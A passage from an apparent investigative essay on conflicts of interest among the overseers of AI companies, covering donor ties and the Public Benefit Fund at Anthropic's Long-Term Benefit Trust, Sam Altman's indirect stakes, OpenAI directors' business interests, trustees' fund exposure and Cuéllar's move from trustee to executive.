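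The stake has probably grown a lot since then. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in its September 2025 funding round to about $1.5 trillion at its public offering in November 2026. If Fortune's figure used the earlier valuation, the same shares would now be worth about $4 billion, less some dilution, or around a sixth of the couple's money, including what they have moved to the nonprofit. On the same assumptions, Anthropic's collapse would now cost Evidence Action nearly $3 million a year, but Bahl left the Trust in January 2026.

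The tie gave the trustees a reason to care what Moskovitz and Tuna thought, but it did not necessarily encourage leniency. The donors had reason to want Anthropic to be valuable, but they also spend heavily on reducing the risks from AI and had reason to want it to be careful. A trustee who wanted their approval might have thought that strict oversight was the best way to get it, even if it lowered the value of the donors' shares. No public evidence suggests that any trustee made a decision with a grant in mind.

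### Why Jason Matheny left

RAND got only a small part of its income from Open Philanthropy and most of the rest from the US government. Yet Matheny was the first trustee to leave, and he left over a conflict of interest.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share the results of safety tests with the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny left the Trust the same month. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid conflicts that might arise with RAND's policy initiatives. It did not mention the grants or the article.

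The conflict would have existed no matter who paid for RAND's research. Matheny was overseeing Anthropic while his staff helped write rules for Anthropic and its competitors. People could have suspected him of protecting the company if the rules were weak, or of burdening its smaller rivals if they were expensive to follow. AI policy was an important part of RAND's work, so he could hardly recuse himself from it there, and leaving the Trust was the cleaner solution.

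The trustees have since chosen two other people who ran policy institutes, and Anthropic has treated their policy knowledge as a qualification. When Fontaine joined in 2025, Anthropic wrote that his appointment addressed the "growing intersection between AI capabilities and geopolitical risks". He runs the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which advises on that subject. According to Anthropic, Cuéllar had co-led California's working group on frontier AI models, although the group published its report before he joined the Trust.

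RAND helped draft a federal order that covered Anthropic, which may explain why RAND's chief executive, Matheny, left the trust while Fontaine, the head of CNAS, could stay. But CNAS also tries to influence government decisions that affect Anthropic, such as which countries may buy advanced chips. If a possible conflict was reason enough for Matheny to leave, it seems to be reason enough for Fontaine too.

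### Money from Anthropic's staff and founders

Anthropic's employees may soon matter more to charities than its early investors. About half of the employees pledge shares through the company's donation programme. Canelakes (2026) explained in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. A long-serving employee who pledges $1 million of stock therefore directs $4 million to charity.

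TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock, and that Anthropic's match would add about $53 billion at $95 a share. The matching programme cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, or about 4% of its operating expenses, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). In *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, Weinberg highlighted the programme's cost to the company's other owners.

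Most of this money has not reached working charities. Many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put their shares in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors take the tax deduction now and choose the recipients later. These accounts have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay in them for years.

The founders' revocable pledge of 80% of their shares is bigger, worth about $112 billion at the offering price, but they have not decided on recipients. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that they could give directly to charities or through foundations and donor-advised funds. Sataua also found that a founder who keeps only 2% of the Class A shares held at the offering can still help decide how the founders' controlling share votes. A founder could therefore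 make a very large gift to a trustee's employer and remain one of the people the trustee is meant to check. Nasdaq's payment limit would not cover such a gift.

Some of the new money may go through the same grantmaker as the old. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and as likely to be one of the two main vehicles for AI wealth, along with the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving has reorganised so that outside donors can join its funds for causes such as global health and AI safety, and on its website it asks for donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it is "increasingly working with donors beyond Good Ventures" (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it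 to grow but not to dominate.

Expectations of this money have already changed what charities receive. Pollard reported that Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, partly because it expected much more future funding for such work. Shah, the chair of Anthropic's Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a global health charity that GiveWell has funded. Anthropic's share price now affects how much money there is for global health.

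The possible effect on CHAI is easier to estimate than the effect on Shah. Canelakes put Anthropic's charitable commitments at about $144 billion on 23 November, excluding the founders' pledges. If CHAI could expect to receive one thousandth of that, or $144 million, a 10% fall in the share price would cost it about $14 million. That money could buy a lot of medicine, and someone who had spent a career in global health might care more about losing it than about a personal loss. But thousands of employees will decide separately where to give, most of them will never know how Shah voted on a director, and few could punish him for it.

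The public summary of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff are close to organisations that benefit from its grants. The policy applies to everyone on the team, so it covers a programme officer whose husband works at Anthropic, but not an Anthropic trustee whose charity gets a grant.

### Charities that own shares but don't vote them

Anthropic's filing includes two irrevocable proxies, which Rijo lists among the company's material contracts. They let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The charities can't take those votes back at will, but they keep the financial benefit of the shares.

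Under this arrangement, neither charity can use votes to press Anthropic for higher profits or for more caution. If either charity employed a trustee or funded a trustee's employer, a conflict would remain even though the trustee owned no shares, because the Trust's decisions could affect Anthropic's share price and therefore how much money the charity had to spend.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a fund that could pay a trustee's employer directly. The company put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a wholly owned subsidiary. The fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions "large donations to traditional nonprofits" and payments to specific groups of people as possible uses, and gives workers losing out because of AI as an example of a problem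 the fund might address.

Anthropic's board decides where the fund's money goes, at least until it approves a different governance structure for the fund, according to passages of the registration statement that Token Runner quotes. The fund is separate from the Trust, Kahn reported, so the trustees do not hand out the money themselves. But the Trust elects four of the board's seven directors. If CHAI applied for a grant, the people considering it would include directors whom CHAI's chief executive, as a trustee, had helped choose and could help remove.

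A charity's chief executive normally has a reason to please whoever controls the money, but here the directors who control it also have a reason to please the chief executive. A director might support the grant to win another term, and a trustee whose charity had received a generous grant might be reluctant to replace the directors who approved it. This could happen without either of them acquiring more Anthropic stock. A grant of 1% of the fund would be about $740 million, more than three times what Moskovitz and Tuna gave Evidence Action in over a decade.

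Anthropic has announced no rule that stops the fund from paying a trustee's employer. The company has ruled out using the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, but ordinary policy research is neither, so a think tank could qualify as well as a health charity. Anthropic has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months and has not said when the fund will start making payments. The company could still exclude trustees' employers, or require a trustee whose employer receives a grant to abstain from votes on the directors who approved it.

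Anthropic said it chose a limited liability company over a tax-exempt charity for flexibility. An American private foundation must publish a list of its grants every year and pay out about 5% of its assets, but a company's subsidiary doesn't have to do either. A private foundation could still give to a public charity run by one of its insiders, so using a company doesn't create this conflict, but it makes the conflict harder for outsiders to spot. The SEC's disclosure rule might cover such a gift, but only if the trustees count as related persons.

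The fund can also give away shares instead of cash. It holds non-voting Class N shares, which generally become voting Class A shares when they pass to an unaffiliated third party, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026). A charity that received them would own part of Anthropic until it sold them. Its chief executive could sit on the Trust and satisfy the no-equity rule while running an organisation with hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic stock. Federal ethics law would treat the charity's shares as the financial interest of an official who ran it, but the Trust's rules may not do the same for a trustee.

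Anyone hoping for a grant from the fund has a stronger interest in Anthropic's share price than an ordinary shareholder does. The board may add up to another 2% of the company to the fund each time the price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The starting point is the offering price of $83, so the first milestone is $124.50. To reach it, the shares must close above that price on at least 90 of 120 trading days, and their ten-day average must also be above it just before the board issues the new shares.

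At the offering price, the fund's original shares were worth about $70 billion. At $124.50, they would be worth about $105 billion, and an extra 2% of the company would bring the total to roughly $150 billion, so a 50% rise in the share price could more than double the fund. Anthropic presents this as an alternative to the escalating stock awards that other technology companies offer their executives. It is a much better use of the money for the public, but it also makes the funding charities hope for depend on the company's growth, and the trustees may sometimes have to support a decision that slows that growth.

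### Payments that Anthropic has already announced

Anthropic has also given money away outside the fund. Canelakes lists $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, $200 million for research on AI and jobs, $150 million for a programme that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. None of the named recipients employs a trustee.

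Of these, the research money is the most likely to reach a trustee's employer. Universities and think tanks do much of the research on labour markets, and the two newest trustees work at Harvard and the Brookings Institution. Ben Bernanke is a prominent economist at Brookings, but a grant to a colleague would hardly affect him, since he doesn't run Brookings or need its salary. A grant to Harvard's economists would probably affect Christopher Stubbs even less, because he is an astrophysicist and the university has a budget of several billion dollars. A grant of the same size to CNAS would be a greater concern, because Fontaine is its chief executive and has to raise its budget.

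Anthropic also offers nonprofits a discount on Claude. A trustee's employer might well use it, but thousands of other organisations could get the same terms, so the discount gives a chief executive little reason to be lenient with the company.

### Who is on the Trust now

Among the organisations whose finances are known, those that relied most on Open Philanthropy no longer have anyone on the Trust. Only Matheny's departure was publicly attributed to a conflict of interest, so the membership may have changed as much through ordinary turnover as through any effort to find trustees with other sources of money.

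Bernanke, Stubbs and Fontaine work for institutions with many donors, which makes any one donor less important. CNAS's published donor list includes technology companies and arms manufacturers as well as Open Philanthropy, and some of these companies have their own interests in AI. For example, a large cloud company that sells computing power to Anthropic may care more about Anthropic's growth than Moskovitz does.

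Shah has the most significant remaining tie of this kind. He chairs the Trust, used to work for GiveWell, and runs a charity in a field that Anthropic's staff and the Public Benefit Fund may both support. Trustees can renew their terms without limit (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so he could still be on the Trust when the fund starts making grants. Anthropic says its trustees are independent of investors, which is true of Shah in the narrow sense that no investor employs him.

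The change in membership has left the Trust with no one who has a background in technical AI safety research. Christiano was the only founding trustee whose main work was in that field. Mowshowitz concluded from the registration statement that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic still lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise.

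The Trust could fill its vacant fifth seat with someone who has that expertise, but many independent AI safety organisations rely on Coefficient Giving, and more of them will probably receive money from Anthropic's employees. A trustee from one of these groups would understand the company's models better than the current four do, but their employer would probably depend more on Anthropic's success than Evidence Action did in 2023. A university researcher with a secure salary or someone who has retired from the field might avoid the problem.

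## Can an overseer without shares profit through the company's investors, suppliers or customers?

An overseer who owns no shares in an AI company may still own part of its electricity supplier, a start-up built on its models, or a fund that invested in it. The best-documented holdings of this kind belong to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He is one of the people overseers should check, but he also sits on the board, and for years he said publicly that he had no equity in the company.

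### Altman's indirect interest in OpenAI

At a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Sam Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he earned enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. He did not mention his indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he had run until 2019. One of its funds had made a small investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

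OpenAI disclosed Altman's Y Combinator interest on its website in 2023. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo used Altman's Senate answer to attack his honesty, according to The Mendocino Voice. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed the interest in court.

Altman's answer to the Senate was literally true, since the fund owned the shares. But Kennedy was asking about money, and Altman stood to make some if OpenAI did well. Altman has called the amount tiny, though even 0.01% of OpenAI was worth $50 million at the company's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

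The OpenAI Startup Fund caused Altman more trouble with his own board. OpenAI launched the fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies and raised $175 million for it from Microsoft and other outside investors. Despite the fund's name, Altman was its legal owner. According to testimony quoted by Rude Vulture, the directors found out after entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked Adam D'Angelo, a director, about possible conflicts of interest. Helen Toner complained in 2024 that Altman had not told the board about the fund while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

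OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name temporarily to set it up quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. In March 2024 it transferred control to one of the fund's partners. The owner of a venture fund's management entity commonly takes about a fifth of the profits, which would be $35 million if a $175 million fund doubled its money. There is no public evidence that Altman was entitled to any such share. The directors' complaint is still reasonable, because they could not judge whether the arrangement was harmless until they knew about it.

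### Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Altman's other investments are much larger. A document shown at the trial listed his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). At the end of 2025, he had $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

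A single decision by OpenAI could have been worth billions of dollars to Altman through his stake in Helion. In a letter to Altman, the House Oversight Committee (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion. Reuters put Helion's existing valuation at $5.4 billion, so Altman's $1.7 billion stake was a little under a third of the company. At $35 billion, the same shares would have been worth about $11 billion, making him some $9 billion richer on paper. He could not have sold quickly at that price, since Helion is a private company with no revenue, but the incentive would still have been very large.

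Owning OpenAI shares would have reduced this conflict. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million for electricity. Altman's share of Helion's gain would be about $31 million. If he also owned 7% of OpenAI, a stake that Bloomberg reported in 2024 was under discussion, he would lose about $7 million as a shareholder. Without the OpenAI shares, he would lose almost nothing. A no-equity rule is meant to stop people from putting profit ahead of the mission, but when someone owns part of a supplier, the rule also removes a reason to bargain hard with it.

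In his defence, Altman testified that he did not sign Helion's first agreement to supply OpenAI with energy, in 2024, and was "recused from it on both sides". He left Helion's board in March 2026, when the two companies were exploring a larger deal. But he also testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal, so the directors already knew what he wanted by the time he stepped aside. Federal ethics law would have barred an official with such a stake from making that recommendation as well as from signing the agreement.

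Altman's recusal from OpenAI's 2024 content deal with Reddit was looser. He owned more than $600 million of Reddit stock when the company went public that year, and Molo accused him of leading the negotiations. Altman answered that other people had been in the room and that OpenAI's board was to approve the final terms. He called this a "standard corporate recusal", although in most boardrooms a recused person leaves the room.

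After a recusal, the remaining negotiators also still work for the recused executive, so an employee who thinks the price is too high has to say so about a company their boss partly owns. According to the press report cited in the House letter, the Helion proposal unnerved some OpenAI employees, and some avoided an internal chat channel about it because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

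Some of the holdings matter much less. Altman's stake in the chip maker Cerebras was worth $3.2 million, so even if Cerebras had doubled in value after its $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, he would have gained less than a thousandth of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. OpenAI has also handled at least one such conflict in a more orderly way. When it bought the start-up Software Applications in October 2025, it disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had invested in the start-up, and said that other executives had led the purchase and that independent board committees had approved it.

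### What the inquiries have established

The House committee wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026 to ask for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts. The board had set up the audit committee after Altman's return in 2023, but OpenAI had not disclosed how it worked. Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to scrutinise OpenAI's documents before an expected public offering. The SEC declined to comment.

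These letters contain suspicions and questions, not findings of wrongdoing. The trial didn't settle the matter either, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The public record establishes what Altman owned and that OpenAI dealt with those companies, but not that OpenAI got worse terms because of him.

OpenAI said during its 2025 restructuring that Altman would not receive equity, and in May 2026 Reuters reported that he still held none directly. OpenAI has since confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If the company goes ahead with an offering, the public version must describe recent transactions in which Altman had a material interest, with approximate dollar values. Outsiders could then compare his account of the recusals with OpenAI's.

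### Hoffman, Taylor and Ogunlesi

Reid Hoffman, Bret Taylor and Adebayo Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board as outside directors, unlike Altman. All three had business interests that OpenAI's decisions could affect.

Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had more such ties than any other outside director. He was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that backed start-ups that might become OpenAI's customers. His charitable foundation was one of the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2019, which OpenAI's rule allowed because only a minority of directors had stakes. He was also a director of Microsoft while it was becoming OpenAI's largest investor. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which built a competing chatbot.

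He left in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with Greylock's investments. Recusing himself instead would have been awkward by then. After ChatGPT's success, a large share of new software companies planned to use OpenAI's models, so almost any decision about prices or access could affect a company Greylock had invested in or wanted to invest in. Resigning resolved these conflicts, but it came a year after he had helped start a competitor.

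Taylor, the board's chair, had a narrower conflict. In 2024 he promised to recuse himself where OpenAI's interests overlapped with those of Sierra, the customer-service chatbot start-up he co-founded. Investors valued Sierra at $10 billion in September 2025, and Taylor presumably owns a large part of it. Sierra uses models from several companies, so an OpenAI price rise would hurt it less than it would hurt a start-up that used only OpenAI's models.

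Boards rarely set prices for individual customers, so OpenAI loses little if Taylor recuses himself from those decisions, as he promised. His promise is harder to apply to strategy. OpenAI sells tools that a business can use to build its own customer-service agent instead of hiring his company, Sierra. If Taylor left every discussion of AI agents, he would miss much of OpenAI's business, but if he stayed, he would help plan products that compete with his own. OpenAI has not published a list of the decisions from which he has recused himself.

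Ogunlesi joined OpenAI's board in January 2025. He runs Global Infrastructure Partners, which the asset manager BlackRock bought in 2024, mostly with its own shares, and he sits on BlackRock's board. His firm joined Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX in a partnership to finance data centres and the power to run them. This is presumably why OpenAI wanted him, since computing capacity is one of its largest expenses. It also means he could gain if OpenAI rented capacity in a data centre his funds owned, or if AI companies kept building data centres.

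Funds affiliated with BlackRock were also among the significant investors in a $13 billion funding round that OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic (2025), announced in September 2025. Ogunlesi, an OpenAI overseer, therefore works for a firm whose funds profit when Anthropic does well. BlackRock manages trillions of dollars, so the Anthropic investment probably matters little to his own finances. A data-centre contract could matter much more, because it would involve the business he founded. OpenAI has reported no recusal arrangement specific to him.

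### Directors of a charity that owns a quarter of the company

An OpenAI director with no outside investments still helps govern the OpenAI Foundation, whose stake in the company was worth $130 billion, or 26% of the total, at the October 2025 restructuring. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would cost the Foundation $13 billion, more than half of the $25 billion it initially committed to spend on health and on making society more resilient to AI. The Foundation also received a warrant for additional shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold after fifteen years.

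The directors can't keep any of this money, but other people judge them by what the charity does with it. Altman told the jury that OpenAI had created "one of largest nonprofits in the world" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). If the Foundation's size is an achievement, a decision that shrinks it looks like a failure, even a decision to hold back a dangerous model.

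A director could sincerely argue that growth serves the mission because it pays for cures. This makes the interest harder to guard against than a private one. Recusal would not help, since all the directors share the interest, and disclosure adds little because everyone already knows about it.

The Foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from special rights, so it apparently does not need a quarter of the stock to stay in control. Most charities would hesitate to keep nearly all their wealth in one company. A gradual sale after a public offering would give the Foundation money it could spend regardless of what happened to OpenAI. But the Foundation would miss any later growth in the value of the shares it sold, which may be why nobody seems eager to do it.

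Anthropic's Trust has no such endowment, since the Public Benefit Fund is separate from it.

### Ben Bernanke and investment firms

Among Anthropic's trustees, Ben Bernanke has the best-known ties to finance. In 2015, the year after he left the Federal Reserve, he became a senior adviser to the hedge fund Citadel and to PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers. Anthropic mentioned only his post at the Brookings Institution when it announced his appointment in July 2026. It is unclear whether he still advised either firm by then.

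In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that trustees hold no equity, "don't share in its profits" and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee who also advised a fund that owned Anthropic stock could meet all of these conditions, because he would own no shares and his advisory fee would come from the fund. If that fee were fixed, he would have little to gain from a higher share price, but a bonus linked to the fund's returns would give him a real but diluted stake in Anthropic.

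Neither Citadel nor PIMCO led Anthropic's September 2025 round or its $65 billion round in May 2026. Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the May round, according to Anthropic (2026). Since Anthropic's listing in November 2026, hedge funds have been able to buy the stock on any trading day. Large investment managers must report their holdings of US-listed shares to the SEC within 45 days of the end of each quarter, so any Anthropic stake Citadel held at the end of 2026 should be public knowledge by mid-February 2027.

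Debt would be harder to trace, because those reports leave out most bonds and private loans. Rijo described an arrangement for up to $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom, which help Anthropic pay rent on its chips. The notes carry 9% interest, which accumulates rather than being paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount for a year, it would owe Broadcom nearly $3.8 billion in interest. A lender gets the same 9% whether Anthropic's share price doubles or stays flat, so it has less reason than a shareholder to favour a gamble. But it still needs Anthropic to earn enough to repay the loan, and a long pause in releasing models could threaten that. Nothing public shows that PIMCO holds any of Anthropic's debt.

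### The directors whom the Trust elects

Anthropic's no-equity rule covers only the trustees. The directors they elect may own shares and may also run companies that buy from Anthropic. The clearest possible example is Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a member of Anthropic's safety and risk committee. Drug companies are natural customers for an AI that can help with biology, although how much Novartis spends on Claude is not established.

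Nasdaq's independence test would hardly ever disqualify a customer's chief executive. The test also covers payments the listed company receives, and the limit is 5% of the recipient's revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic reported revenue running at more than $47 billion a year. At that rate, Novartis would have to spend over $2.3 billion a year on Claude before the test disqualified its chief executive, Narasimhan. The percentage measures how much Anthropic depends on Novartis, but an overseer's judgment is more likely to suffer if his own company depends on Anthropic.

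A customer wants low prices and useful models from Anthropic, but not necessarily a higher share price. Those interests can matter for safety in a way that a share price does not. Suppose the committee considered stricter limits on what Claude may answer about viruses. The limits could slow legitimate drug research, and a drug company's chief executive would understand this well. His knowledge would help the committee avoid a clumsy rule, but he would also have a commercial reason to prefer a loose one. There is no evidence that Narasimhan has faced such a choice, or that he put Novartis first in any decision.

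Reed Hastings, another director elected by the Trust, co-founded Netflix, which could plausibly use Claude for software or its productions. The same calculation applies, though Netflix has a less obvious interest in limits on biology. Chris Liddell's best-known previous jobs were in government and as finance chief at large companies.

Jay Kreps, whom the Trust elected in 2024, resigned in May 2026. He had led Confluent, a data software company that IBM agreed to buy in December 2025. loops presumed, without citing evidence, that he left because of a conflict of interest. This is plausible, since IBM also sells AI products, but the sale of Confluent may have given him other reasons to leave.

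Whatever the reason, his departure weakened the Trust. loops reported that the seat was still empty on 7 October, leaving three directors elected by the Trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict himself. For over four months, the Trust's directors could not outvote the others. Resignation removes a director's conflict, but if the Trust is slow to find a replacement, management can gain more power than the conflict would have given it.

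### Suppliers that own Anthropic shares

Many of the companies that sell to Anthropic now own part of it. Zinner reported that Anthropic's final prospectus listed Amazon's stake as 14.6% and Google's as 13.4%. Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC. AMD's purchase partly fulfilled an earlier promise to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic put AMD's chips to use.

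An overseer who owned Broadcom shares would have three links to Anthropic. Anthropic rents Broadcom's equipment, it may borrow from Broadcom to pay the rent, and Broadcom has bought about $1 billion of its shares. The equipment is probably the most important link, because a decision to train fewer large models would reduce Broadcom's sales even if Anthropic's share price didn't change.

Amazon already profits greatly from its Anthropic shares. Its quarterly report showed that its Anthropic preferred stock rose in value by $50.5 billion in three months of 2026, according to AllMind. The trustees' portfolios are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them owns Amazon stock. But many Americans with savings do, so it would be surprising if none of the trustees held some through a fund.

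### How much a fund is worth to an overseer

Because Anthropic is publicly listed, an overseer can easily own its stock through a fund without choosing to. The overseer's exposure is the value of their investment in the fund multiplied by Anthropic's weight in it, and their gain is that exposure multiplied by the percentage change in Anthropic's share price.

Suppose a trustee has $1 million in a fund that tracks the whole US stock market, and that the market is worth $70 trillion. Such funds usually weight companies by the value of their publicly tradable shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering put 1.127 billion shares on the market. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, those shares were worth about $100 billion, or 0.14% of the whole market, so the trustee would have about $1,400 in Anthropic.

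The fund would also own Amazon and Google, which together held 28% of Anthropic, worth about $420 billion at the company's $1.5 trillion valuation. That stake equals roughly 0.6% of the market, so it adds about $6,000 to the trustee's exposure. Most of the exposure would therefore come through these two companies and would have existed before the listing. A technology fund holds fewer companies, so each can have a much larger weight. The table uses an assumed weight of 5% for Anthropic and the 7.1% rise from the $83 offering price to $88.91.

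| $1 million invested in | Anthropic's weight | Exposure | Gain from a 7.1% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad fund, counting only its own Anthropic shares | 0.14% | $1,400 | About $100 |
| The same fund, counting Amazon's and Google's stakes too | 0.74% | $7,400 | About $530 |
| A technology fund | 5% (assumed) | $50,000 | About $3,600 |

The gain from the broad fund is too small to worry about, especially for people as successful as the trustees. The gain from the technology fund isn't alarming either, but it grows with the investment. A trustee with $5 million in the fund would lose $50,000 if the shares fell by 20%. Federal ethics rules also treat the two kinds of fund differently, exempting diversified mutual funds entirely but sector funds only up to $50,000.

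These weights will change. Some index providers make a new company wait before they add it, so an S&P 500 fund may own no Anthropic shares directly for now. As employees and early investors become free to sell, more of the stock will count as tradable and Anthropic's weight in broad funds should rise, up to a little over 2% if all of it counted. That would increase the trustee's exposure even if the trustee did nothing.

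A trustee could avoid all of this exposure only by choosing a fund that left out Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and most of the large chip makers, which would be an unusual choice for retirement savings. A rule against holding sector funds or individual shares in Anthropic's main partners would be much easier to follow, and would remove nearly all the exposure that could plausibly affect a vote.

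## Does the prospect of a job at the company compromise an overseer?

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust for six and a half months before he became an executive at the company. There is no public evidence that he did Anthropic any favours as a trustee. But a future job differs from a grant or an investment because the managers under supervision usually decide who gets it.

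### From the Trust to the executive team

Cuéllar already planned to return to Stanford when Anthropic announced his appointment to the Trust on 21 January 2026, and the announcement mentioned this plan. Six days earlier, the Carnegie Endowment's *Carnegie Board of Trustees to Appoint New President* (2026) had reported that he would step down as the think tank's president in July and return to Stanford to run the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS) and a scholarship programme. Stanford University (2026) added that he would rejoin its law faculty.

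Cuéllar took over at CASBS in July. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and government relations worldwide. He gave up both Stanford directorships on 10 August and took leave from the law school, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Abby Smith Rumsey, who chairs the CASBS board, said the change "comes as a surprise to all of us".

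In January, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, welcomed Cuéllar to the Trust, where he helped to choose the directors who supervise her and her brother. By August he was reporting to her, according to Dastin's (2026) Reuters article *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the company had chosen Cuéllar, a consensus builder with wide government experience and knowledge of AI. Anthropic needed someone like that because the Pentagon had blacklisted its technology and the Trump administration had temporarily barred it from selling its two best models to foreigners. Cuéllar had also co-led a study that informed SB 53, a California law on AI safety reporting and whistleblowers that Anthropic endorsed. These are good reasons to hire him, but they don't explain how Anthropic or the Trust handled his conflict of interest while he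 was still a trustee. Anthropic declined to make him available for an interview.

The move attracted little public criticism. Rumsey was talking about CASBS's loss, not Anthropic's governance. Dastin quoted only one outside commentator, Oren Cass, a friend of Cuéllar's and the founder of a conservative think tank, who expected Cuéllar to be "open-minded" towards the administration.

### What the Trust did while Cuéllar was a trustee

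From January until July, the Trust had only three members: Cuéllar, Neil Buddy Shah and Richard Fontaine. If they decided by majority, two votes were enough, so a trustee who hoped for a job would have had more influence than on a full Trust of five.

The Trust appointed Ben Bernanke on 9 July, 26 days before Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job. The appointment doesn't look like a favour to management, because Bernanke is a famous economist who hardly needs the company's approval, and filling an empty seat made the Trust stronger.

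The Trust's choices of Anthropic directors mattered more. It probably elected Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to the board during these months, since in January Shah had credited the departing trustees with appointing "board members like Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings" and had not mentioned Liddell or Narasimhan. Nobody has suggested that management wanted either of them because they would be lenient.

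The Trust also had Kreps's board seat to fill after he resigned in May 2026. The seat stayed empty through Cuéllar's final ten weeks as a trustee, which favoured management. An overseer who wanted to please the company could have done so just by being slow to fill it. But the seat was still empty two months after Cuéllar left, which suggests that the delay had little to do with him.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It confidentially filed a draft registration statement in June, according to Kahn, and the eventual offering gave the founders their 50.1% of the votes. The trustees may have discussed this arrangement, but their advice to the company is private.

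### What Anthropic has not disclosed

No public statement gives the date when Anthropic and Cuéllar began to discuss the job, and there is only weak evidence about the timing. Companies often take more than a few weeks to recruit a senior executive, so the talks could easily have started before Bernanke's appointment. But Cuéllar started a new post at Stanford in July, which he would have been unlikely to do if he already expected to leave, and this suggests that the offer came late.

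In the Bernanke announcement, Anthropic described the trustees as "independent of the company's management and investors". That description was wrong about Cuéllar, one of the four people it covered, if he was already discussing a job under the company's president, but it was accurate when published if the talks began later in July.

Anthropic has not said whether Cuéllar recused himself from Trust business during the talks, or whether Shah and Fontaine knew about them. In announcing the hire, it wrote only that he had "stepped down from the Trust to join the company" and that the Trust would choose a successor in the normal way. A senior federal official who starts negotiating for an outside job must notify an ethics office in writing within three business days. If Cuéllar sent his fellow trustees a similar notice, it would answer most of the questions about timing.

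Cuéllar's pay is also unknown, including whether it came with stock. Anthropic will have to report the 2026 pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers, so his pay will become public this way only if he is one of those three. If he counts as a company officer under securities law, he must report his shareholdings to the SEC. Those reports could show how much stock he received, but not when Anthropic first offered it to him.

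The timing would matter more if the pay included stock. Anthropic's valuation rose from $965 billion in May to about $1.5 trillion at its offering in November. A hypothetical award of $10 million in shares at May's price would have been worth about $15 million by November, less some dilution. A trustee with such an offer would have owned no shares but would have had much the same interest in the share price as an employee.

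Anthropic gave no date for Cuéllar's exit from the Trust earlier than the announcement of his new job. Either there was no cooling-off period between the two roles, or it was very short, or somebody waived it.

### Why a job can matter before anyone offers it

Even without a job offer, an overseer has a reason to please management if she thinks an offer is possible and that her conduct will make it more or less likely.

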